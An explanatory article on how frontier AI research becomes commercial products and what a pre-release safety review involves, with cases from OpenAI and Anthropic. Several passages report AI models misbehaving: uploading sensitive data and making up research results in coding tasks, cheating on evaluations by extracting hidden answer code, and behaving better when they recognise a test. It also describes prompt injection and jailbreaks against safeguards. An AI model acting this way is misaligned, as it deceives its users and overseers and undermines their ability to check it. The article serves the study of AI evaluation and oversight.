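# Safety review before AI research is released as a commercial product

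## How a research result becomes a commercial AI product

Pre-release review consists of the tests, reports and decisions between training an AI model and releasing it to customers. It matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, and someone could use the same abilities to do harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the few companies that build these models. Usually the company that trains a model also tests it, decides whether it is safe enough to sell, and earns the money from selling it.

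A research result goes through several steps before it reaches customers, and the last of them happen very quickly. Where a safety review can fit depends on these steps.

### From experiment to checkpoint

The route from research to product starts with small experiments, which Calvin French-Owen described in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) after a little over a year as an engineer at the company. Researchers change the training algorithm or the mix of training data, test the change at small scale and study the results. Promising changes go into a bigger run. When he asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. A research result in this setting can be an unpublished training method that goes straight into the next model.

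Pretraining is the largest training run. The developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The result is a base model, which fluently continues any text, including harmful text, but makes a poor assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into something people will pay for. OpenAI (2022) described how it trained ChatGPT in the launch announcement. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on them (trained it further on this smaller, chosen set of data). Trainers then ranked alternative replies by quality. OpenAI used the rankings to build a reward model, a second network that scores replies roughly as a human rater would, and used reinforcement learning to train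 the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. It repeated this cycle several times. The model learned to decline harmful requests through the same process. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the model "automatically learned refusal behavior" from the raters' preferences.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a team of more than 30 people, improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training. The term now also covers methods that let a model use more computing power for each output. A test of the base model therefore goes out of date as post-training proceeds.

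During training, engineers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and the company picks one as its candidate for release. Testers evaluate a particular checkpoint, but training may continue while they work. For example, if early users find the candidate too wordy or too willing to help with harmful requests, the post-training team may train it further to fix the problem. The company then sells a later checkpoint than the one the testers evaluated. Only further testing can show how far the earlier results still apply, because that depends on what the extra training changed.

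### From checkpoint to customer

The first users of a model are often staff at the company that built it. This internal deployment, which may happen before or without any sale, carries its own risks because staff may give the model access to valuable code and systems. It also generates product ideas. OpenAI employees were using several home-made coding tools months before the company sold a coding agent, a system that carries out programming tasks on its own. At Anthropic, marketing and data staff used Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, for work that had little to do with programming, and Anthropic says this led to a later product for office workers.

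The company may next offer a preview to selected customers. In a staged release, it then opens access to successively larger groups, deciding before each step whether to proceed. In a general release, any customer can have the product. Some companies instead release open weights, which means they publish the model's parameters. Anyone can then run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

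Customers receive much more than a model checkpoint. The company gives the model standing instructions, connects it to tools such as a web browser, and sets how much computing power each answer may use. It also adds safeguards to limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and account checks. OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a separate filter to warn about or block certain unsafe content, and told users to expect the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. Any of these parts can change after testing and before the product is sold.

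Changes of this kind can make a product safer or introduce new risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. But a model that did well in conversation may behave differently once it can delete files or follow instructions it finds on a web page, so reviewing the model alone is not enough to assess the product.

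### Three launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and outside developers had been able to build closely related models into their own software for almost a year. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, gave the timeline in an August 2025 podcast interview, Rachitsky's *Inside ChatGPT*. A group of volunteers spent a couple of months on prototypes, including a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. He said people who tried these kept wanting to use them for something else, so the team settled on an open-ended chat window. The team launched it ten days after deciding to ship, planning to look at the data after the holidays and then wind the product down.

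The testing went beyond those ten days. Beta testers had used earlier versions for a few months, John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Heaven. Staff and outside groups had done some red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system behave harmfully). But the team kept the standard it had used for earlier models. Agarwal reasoned that GPT-3.5 was already public and already "safe enough". Schulman thought ChatGPT should be ready to release if it was more factual and safer than what was already available, and "limited evaluations" seemed to confirm that it was.

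This was a defensible judgement about the model, since ChatGPT's raw abilities differed little from those of its predecessors on standard benchmarks, but it did not account for the size of the audience. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in an office betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. OpenAI's president announced a million within five days. Many employees outside the project, including people in safety functions, did not realise the launch had happened, according to the same report. Flaws that the team had knowingly tolerated in a modest experiment became urgent once millions of people could encounter them.

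OpenAI's Codex agent followed a longer path. A user gives it a programming task, and it works alone in its own environment before returning a proposed change to the code. In November 2024 the company set a goal of launching such an agent during 2025. French-Owen writes that three or four prototypes were in circulation before it decided to push for a launch, and that the work began in earnest after a "slightly chaotic" merger of two teams. The agent launched publicly on 16 May 2025, seven weeks after the first lines of code were written. In that time about 17 people built the environment in which the agent runs, fine-tuned a custom model for code edits and gave the agent access to the internet. Willison noted that OpenAI also released codex-mini that day, a new model fine-tuned from an existing one.

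The night before Codex launched, five team members stayed up until 4 a.m. to deploy it, then came back for an 8 a.m. announcement. In the next 53 days, Codex generated about 630,000 publicly visible code changes.

French-Owen does not mention a safety review in his account of the sprint. That is weak evidence that none took place, because he was writing about engineering, and elsewhere in the essay he says that many people at OpenAI develop safety systems, focusing more on practical risks, such as abuse and help with biological weapons, than on theoretical ones. The omission does suggest that any review played little part in the daily work of the people building the product. He recalls that the team worked most weekends "because every week counted".

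The third case took even less time. Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, and Willison (2026) reported the launch that day in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*. Cowork lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read, edit and create files in folders on the user's own computer, and it can work on a task for an hour without further instructions. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that his team built it in about a week and a half. Felix Rieseberg, who worked on it, also said in Every's *Vibe Check* that it took that long from the start of the sprint, but added that the team had been prototyping ideas since before Christmas.

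Anthropic widened access to Cowork in steps. Subscribers to the most expensive personal plan, at $100 or $200 a month, got it first. Subscribers to the $20 plan got it after four days, and business customers after eleven. A Windows version followed on 10 February. Anthropic called Cowork a research preview throughout, even once every paying customer could use it. The label described how finished the product was more than how many people had access.

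Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), warned that Claude could delete local files if a user instructed it to, and that it might misread instructions. It also warned that attackers might plant text on the internet to redirect the model, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic said that it had built defences, described agent safety as "still an active area of development in the industry", and advised users to take precautions. The company had therefore identified these risks before launch and left customers partly responsible for managing them.

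All three intervals were reported by people who built the products and had reason to be proud of their speed. The intervals also start at different points: the decision to ship for ChatGPT, the first line of code for Codex, and the start of a sprint for Cowork. None includes earlier prototypes or the training of the underlying model. GPT-3.5 finished training roughly ten months before ChatGPT launched. A reviewer who started then would have had those ten months, though not with the version that finally shipped, while one who waited for the decision to launch would have had ten days.

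### Why the last stretch is so short

Most of the work on an AI product is done before anyone designs it, because one general model can serve many products. Cowork shares its foundations with Claude Code, and Every describes it as the same intelligence as Claude's ordinary chat, but with a different way of interacting. The meeting bot and the coding tool that OpenAI's volunteers tried in 2022 were likewise different interfaces to one technology. A company that already has the model needs to build only the interface, and it may be tempted to assume that the earlier safety review covers the new interface too.

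A software company can release a finished AI product by copying files to servers. A carmaker must first set up a production line, and the months this takes give inspectors a natural time to look. AI's closest equivalent to a manufacturing limit is the supply of the specialised chips that run the models, and the Codex team had to forecast how much capacity the launch would need. Once the chips are in place, though, "you flip a switch and you get traffic from day 1", as French-Owen puts it. Any pause for inspection therefore happens only if the company or the law requires it.

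Researchers often help build the product. About four of the 17 people on the Codex team were researchers. ChatGPT's volunteers included someone from research who had once written some server code and someone from the supercomputing team who had once made an iPhone app. OpenAI has had a separate Applied group since 2020, with a charter to bring the laboratory's research to the world safely, according to one of the group's early managers in The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter. But the group is part of the same company, so the model never has to pass to an independent buyer or manufacturer who could refuse it.

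More recently, AI models have begun to write the code for these products. Cherny said that Claude Code produced "pretty much" all of Cowork's code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code*. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product without writing any code by hand, and estimates that this took about a tenth of the usual time. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding agents, so these claims also promote their products. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, products are taking less time to build, and nothing in these accounts suggests that safety testing is getting faster too.

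Updates reach users faster than the first release does. The model runs on the company's servers, so when engineers replace it, every user of the app gets the new version with their next message. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025. OpenAI updated it several times in the first three months after launch, partly to block tricks that users had found for getting around its refusals. Anthropic gave Cowork a separate tab in its app so that it could ship changes almost daily without disrupting the chat product.

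Turley told Rachitsky that before ChatGPT, every change to the model broke the applications developers had built on it. This was one reason OpenAI wanted its own consumer product, where it could make changes freely. A company that can do this can fix a fault for all users within hours, but it can also introduce a new fault just as widely. A safety review done only at launch covers just the first of many versions.

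### Laboratories built around products

Companies have also reorganised in ways that bring research closer to sales, CNBC reported in May 2025 after speaking to more than a dozen AI professionals, some of them former employees of those companies. Meta founded its Fundamental AI Research unit, FAIR, about a decade before ChatGPT's success to work on hard problems of the kind universities usually take on. After the company began large layoffs in late 2022, managers directed FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. From 2024 Meta's chief product officer oversaw the unit. Former employees said that the GenAI group, which built Meta's Llama models and assistant, was drawing computing power and staff away from FAIR.

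Meta rejected the implication. A spokesperson told CNBC that its commitment to FAIR "remains strong", and Joelle Pineau, the unit's departing head, said that exploratory research still had strong support. The company named one of FAIR's cofounders to succeed her. The replies were about intentions and did not contradict the former employees' account of where the staff and computers had gone.

Google's research group Google Brain became part of DeepMind, the division that leads the development of the company's AI products. In a February 2025 memo, Google cofounder Sergey Brin urged AI staff to "turbocharge" their efforts and stop "building nanny products". OpenAI also came to combine research with product development, but it started as a research laboratory and happened on a hugely popular product. Its staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in the year after French-Owen joined.

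When research and product teams work this closely, the researchers who know a model's weaknesses best are available as the product team makes its choices. But the closeness also means that fewer people at the company have work that does not depend on the launch, and someone who has doubts about a model may have to argue against their own manager's deadline.

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some of its expert testers had said before the launch that its behaviour felt "off". CNBC reported that the company later called this decision "the wrong call". For every step from the first checkpoint to the latest update, someone has to decide who checks which version, when they check it, and what power they have to stop the release.

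## What a full safety review before release consists of

No standard sets out a complete safety review for a frontier model. Older industries have a general procedure for managing risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares it stage by stage with what AI companies do. Under this procedure, a developer decides what its system is for and how much risk it will accept. It then looks for ways the system could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe each is, and compares the estimates with the limit it set. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the system again.

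A full safety review of a frontier model has roughly eight steps. Several usually run at once, and the developer returns to an earlier step after a bad result. The last column below gives the result that should stop a launch, although not all companies hold themselves to it.

| Step | Question for the reviewers | Who usually does the work | Result that should stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define uses and harms | Who will use this, and how could it hurt someone? | Product, safety and policy staff | A serious, foreseeable harm that nobody plans to test for or control |
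| Capability evaluations | Could the model give real help with something dangerous? | The company's evaluation team and subject experts | A dangerous ability without safeguards to match |
| Conduct tests | Does the model deceive people or exceed its instructions? | Alignment researchers at the company | Serious misconduct that the product's controls would miss |
| Red teaming of safeguards | Can someone get past the protections? | Staff and outside specialists | A repeatable way to obtain dangerous help |
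| External evaluation | Do outsiders reach the same findings? | Private or government testers | A serious disagreement that nobody has resolved |
| Risk report or safety case | Does the evidence show that the system is safe enough? | Safety staff, then reviewers who did not write it | An essential claim without good evidence |
| Recorded decision | Release, restrict, delay or cancel? | Senior management, advised by safety staff | Risk above the limit set at the start |
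| Monitoring and withdrawal | How will the company notice a failure and undo the release? | Operations, security and safety staff | No working way to restrict or withdraw the product |

### Uses, harms and acceptable risk

A frontier model has almost unlimited uses, unlike a narrow product, and reviewers must also consider foreseeable misuse. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues, though engineers in other fields have methods for doing so. In one, a group goes through a system asking "what if" questions about things like timing and amount. In another, the group starts from an accident and works backwards to its possible causes. A group applying the first method to an agent such as Cowork would ask, for example, what happens if the user's instruction has two meanings, if the agent deletes ten folders where the user meant one, or if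 a web page contains instructions of its own.

The developer should also set the limit of acceptable risk at this stage, before anyone has seen test results or announced a launch date. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

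AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Ability is easier to test than the probability of harm. But the same ability can be much more dangerous in one product than in another, depending on who has access to it and what prevents them from using it to cause harm.

Many developers also judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to some baseline. For ChatGPT in 2022, the baseline was the models already available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared that model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

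Comparing a new model with an earlier or competing one saves work and is often reasonable, because a weaker model with similar training is unlikely to bring a new danger. But if each model is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, or as risky as a competitor's, the total risk can grow substantially without any single release looking alarming. The comparison also carries forward any mistake in the original assessment.

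### Testing the model and its safeguards

In a capability evaluation, testers give the model tasks that stand in for dangerous work, such as finding flaws in software. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or only that the testers did not elicit its full ability. Serious elicitation therefore requires good tools, plenty of computing power and repeated attempts, but evaluations often provide less of these than customers or attackers will have later.

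Testers also need a version of the model that does not refuse. When Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. The result is closer to what an attacker would get after bypassing the model's refusals.

Testing can start before the final checkpoint exists. OpenAI (2024) wrote that more than 70 external experts helped assess GPT-4o, and that it used weaknesses found in earlier checkpoints to build evaluations for later ones. This partly solves the problem of a model changing during its review, provided that someone repeats the important tests on the version that ships.

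Reviewers still have to turn a capability score into an estimate of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of criminals who attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminals must collect email addresses, write convincing messages and produce the malicious program. A model may add a lot of danger if it removes their hardest step, but little if it only speeds up a step they already find easy. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with AI help, but these are slow and expensive.

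Some tests also become too easy. After Opus 5 came out, the blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy evaluations were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". That phrase is unkind, but once every recent model passes a test, the score no longer separates them and the company has to rely on expert judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

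Conduct tests check how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests for known problems, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which testers look for bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that each has gaps.

In deployment simulation, one of its methods, OpenAI has a new model respond in place of an earlier one in real user conversations. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to unapproved services or making up research results.

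OpenAI said the rate was higher than for earlier models but low in absolute terms. Whether it is low enough depends on the product. If the employees' tasks were typical, a programmer who gave the agent 20 tasks a day would run into such an action about once every 20 working days. A company that had not set a limit beforehand would have no principled way to decide whether this rate should stop the launch.

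A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, then added one line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. If they hold up, a model's good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

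Red teaming of the safeguards assumes that someone wants the model to do harm. Testers try to get round the model's refusals with prompts called jailbreaks, and to evade the filters and account checks around it. They usually succeed somewhere. In one public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Reviewers therefore learn more by asking how much effort an attack takes, how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether another safeguard would catch it.

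Safety engineers rank protections by how well they tend to last. Designs that remove the hazard rank first, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for the user, who may not follow it. Anthropic's advice that Cowork customers take precautions belongs in the last group. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is closest to the first, but filtering that much data is difficult, and removing an ability after training often fails because attackers can restore it.

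### External evaluation

Outside testers can repeat the company's tests, run their own, or check its reasoning. Testers who see only a model's answers tend to miss risks, so deeper checks may require access to its internal workings or training data. Developers worry that such access could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had fairly broad access to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a second version it called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem. OpenAI also gave updated answers to a risk questionnaire. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

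METR then found that it could not reliably measure the model's ability because the model cheated so often. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. If METR counted cheating as success, the figure rose above 270 hours. METR endorsed neither number. Reviewers benefit from learning that a central measurement has failed, even if a company might prefer a cleaner result.

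An evaluator can also review a written argument without testing the model again. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, so METR could check claims that the public could not. METR published its review in March, about a month after the date of the version of the report it assessed. A review that arrives after release is too late to stop that release, though it can improve the next decision.

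Independence is harder to arrange than access. Studies of early audits found that the developer often chose and paid the evaluator, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Even an evaluator who takes no payment depends on the developer for access to its next model.

### The safety case

A release decision requires an argument as well as test results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check.

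Suppose a company wants to sell a coding agent to businesses. It worries that the agent will upload confidential files without permission, and decides beforehand to accept this in no more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It claims that the agent stays within that limit, and argues that a file gets out only if the model tries to upload it and a filter fails to block the attempt.

To gather evidence, the company runs 40,000 simulated tasks. The model attempts 100 forbidden uploads, and the filter blocks 98 of them. The other two files get out, a rate of 1 in 20,000 tasks, which is half the limit.

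The filter is the weakest part of the case, which holds only if the filter blocks at least 96% of attempts. A sample of 100 is too small to establish that. The filter missed two, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would put the agent well over the limit. Real attempts may also differ from simulated ones, especially if an attacker has planted instructions that both cause the upload and disguise it. The company could test the filter on many more attempts, including disguised ones, or it could make the agent ask the user before any upload and then test whether users read the question.

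Even if sound, this case would cover only file uploads and would not show whether the same agent could help someone break into a computer network.

Real safety cases have the same structure on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 bases its argument on experience with earlier models, the alignment assessment, and the claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment. It includes that claim because a model that can deceive its testers makes their results unreliable.

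Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour without the company knowing is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it, each rating such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on a particular kind of evidence, such as experience with earlier models or the alignment tests. Several moderate reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they give much less support if one mistake could undermine them all. For example, if Anthropic's methods were bad at detecting a certain kind of misalignment, they could have missed it in both the earlier models and the new one.

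Anthropic lists this sort of weakness among the report's limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Outside reviewers can use these stated limitations to decide what to examine more closely, though stating them does not fix them.

Ziosi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems with well-understood failures. When hazards are numerous and poorly defined, a tidy argument can give false confidence because it leaves out dangers nobody thought of. This is a better reason for not treating a safety case as proof than for doing without one, since a company that launches without a written argument still relies on an unwritten one.

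### The decision and the plan for withdrawal

A deployment decision protocol is a set of rules for deciding whether and how to release a system. It should specify what evidence the decision-makers need, who may object, and what the company will do in response to each result. Besides launching or cancelling, a company can open access gradually, admit only verified customers, keep the model on its own servers, or delay the release while it adds safeguards. After adding safeguards, it must assess the risk again. If the risk is still too high, it should halt the release or recall a model already in use.

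OpenAI described a simple protocol in its 2024 list of safety practices. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the board oversees the decision. A written record should include the version tested, the objections and the reasons for overruling them. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of how it turned out. thezvi made this distinction in *Claude Opus 4.6*, where he agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the process behind it was "breaking down".

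Safety review protocols rarely explain how to combine different risks. A model might pass the tests for biological weapons risk, come close to the limit for cyberattacks and do badly on mental health. Company frameworks mostly judge each risk separately. Experts have not agreed on whether one unacceptable risk should always block a release, or on how to add up several moderate ones. Cost-benefit analysis helps little when the worst harms are uncertain and fall on people who never bought the product.

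The review continues after launch. The company needs to know where customers use the model, what they do with it and what harm follows, and it should compare this with what it predicted. It also needs a tested way to switch off a tool, restrict a group of users or return to an earlier version. To do this, it must keep the earlier version available and decide in advance who can order the change at any hour. A company can't withdraw open weights after releasing them, so the review before release has to be more thorough.

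### Reviewing the product as well as the model

A test of the bare model leaves out the tools and web access that made prompt injection a danger for Cowork. It also leaves out other product features, such as memory, which may carry a mistake from one session into the next, and a friendly persona, which may encourage flattery. Models already tend to flatter because training rewards answers that people approve of.

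A full review also considers who will use the product. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. Companies often test behaviour in short exchanges, which would not reveal harm that builds up over months. A product open to teenagers needs tests of long-term use by vulnerable people, as well as age checks and a way to bring in human help.

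Sometimes the product corrects a fault in the model. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the model had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. The company largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on claude.ai. This protects people who use claude.ai, but customers of other apps built on the same model do not automatically get the correction, because the developers of those apps write their own instructions.

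The product can substitute a different model for some tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to screen a coding agent's actions before they take effect. A reviewer of the finished product therefore has to test the routing, the screening, and both models.

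There is no agreed standard for when an update needs a new review. A trivial change, such as fixing a spelling mistake in a menu, can be released without one. A new round of training calls for a new review, at least for the tests it could affect, and so do more computing power per answer, new tools or permissions, weaker safeguards, and opening the product to a more vulnerable group. The new review can be proportionate to the change. If engineers add web access, they should repeat the tests for planted instructions but may not need to repeat every biology test.

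New evidence can also reopen a review of an unchanged product. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

### A recent example: Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model covers dangerous capabilities, misalignment, cyberattacks, ordinary misuse and behaviour as an agent.

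Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The CB-2 finding depends partly on whether the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 was right. Based on this assessment, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

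Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best results to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, carrying over the assessment in its August risk report.

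The cyber results were more mixed. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, but Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop new kinds of attack. The company found no jailbreak of critical severity, but it still set its filters to block more than necessary while it improved them, accepting that they would stop some legitimate work.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. In ordinary multi-turn conversations, it handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled surveillance and influence operations worse. A product team can use these results to see which faults the surrounding safeguards must catch.

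The card's summary cites outside support for one main finding, that Opus 5.5 is still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers and has not led to a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for ten business days and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. It worked without payment and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

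METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds, and it did not assess alignment. Its work is therefore not evidence for the CB-2 finding or the low misalignment rating. Anthropic's launch page names Frontier Design as another external evaluator but does not say what it tested. A reader who sees only that "external evaluators" tested the model could easily assume they confirmed more than they did.

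In later outside tests by peralice, part of an unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 took forbidden shortcuts in about 30% of runs, some three times as often as the newer Fable 5.2. The results show how much a judgment of a model's conduct depends on the choice of test. They do not refute Anthropic's audit, which covered a different and much wider set of situations.

In another post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cited Anthropic's own analysis of its audit transcripts. In 36% of the transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% of those for the later Mythos 5.2, the analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good result. The awareness might have made no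 practical difference, or it might have made the model look safer than it is.

### Settled practice and open disputes

Leading developers broadly accept that they should test capabilities before release, try to break their own safeguards, publish some account of the results and monitor for abuse afterwards. OpenAI's 2024 list already included internal and external testing, monitoring and a formal decision process. American guidance and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for monitoring after release and, in some circumstances, outside assessors.

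The depth of this work still varies a good deal. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi found OpenAI's system card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's very long ones. Length is a poor measure of quality, but a short card gives outsiders less to check.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems by what is missing. Some require scientific knowledge that does not exist yet. Researchers do not agree on how to keep capability tests valid as models improve, how much access an external evaluator needs, or how to remove a dangerous ability so that it does not return. A company cannot settle these questions by following its existing procedure more carefully.

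Other problems arise because older risk management methods do not fit frontier AI well. Limits on acceptable risk should refer to actual harm, but capability thresholds do so only indirectly. The dispute over safety cases is partly about whether a method built for stable machines works for a system that changes every few weeks.

The remaining gaps are mostly failures to do what people already agree on. Developers don't need a scientific advance to list foreseeable misuses, apply their risk limits consistently and record who approved internal use of a model. They could also give evaluators more independence, though they would lose some control over what the evaluators publish and when.

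## The case for releasing early, in stages, and learning from use

Even a careful review before release depends on guesses about what people will do with a product. Some developers conclude that they should release a system early, to a few people or in a weaker form, and use the results to decide what to do next. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Supporters argue that no laboratory can foresee how people will use a system, that small steps give society time to adapt, and that companies find and fix faults faster once a system is in use.

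### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first tried a staged release in 2019, with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with convincing text. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried people would misuse the full one. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

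OpenAI does not seem to have planned all of this from the start. MIT Technology Review reported that the company adopted the term "staged release" only in May, when it revised its earlier decision to withhold the full model. Some researchers had thought that decision a sensible precaution, while others had dismissed it as a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. AI researchers usually published their models, and critics saw nothing special in this one.

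Four academic institutions studied GPT-2 for OpenAI between releases. Cornell University surveyed people on how credible they found its text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the final increase was small. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

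OpenAI and its partners could have done most of this research without releasing anything, since the partners already had the unreleased full model. Public use mainly added the observation that little misuse had been found. But OpenAI would have had difficulty detecting misuse, because people ran the published models on their own computers. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

OpenAI also could not control the timetable for long. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model over five times as large. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Its restraint gained a few months, partly because a few other groups followed its lead. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, chose not to release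 the large version of GPT-2, and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of its own text generator.

### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as the product of an outdated view. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two pictures of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the discontinuous picture, AI jumps from toy problems to world-changing ones. Developers can only rehearse for that moment, so they treat today's systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. In the continuous picture, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. On this view, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes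 safety."

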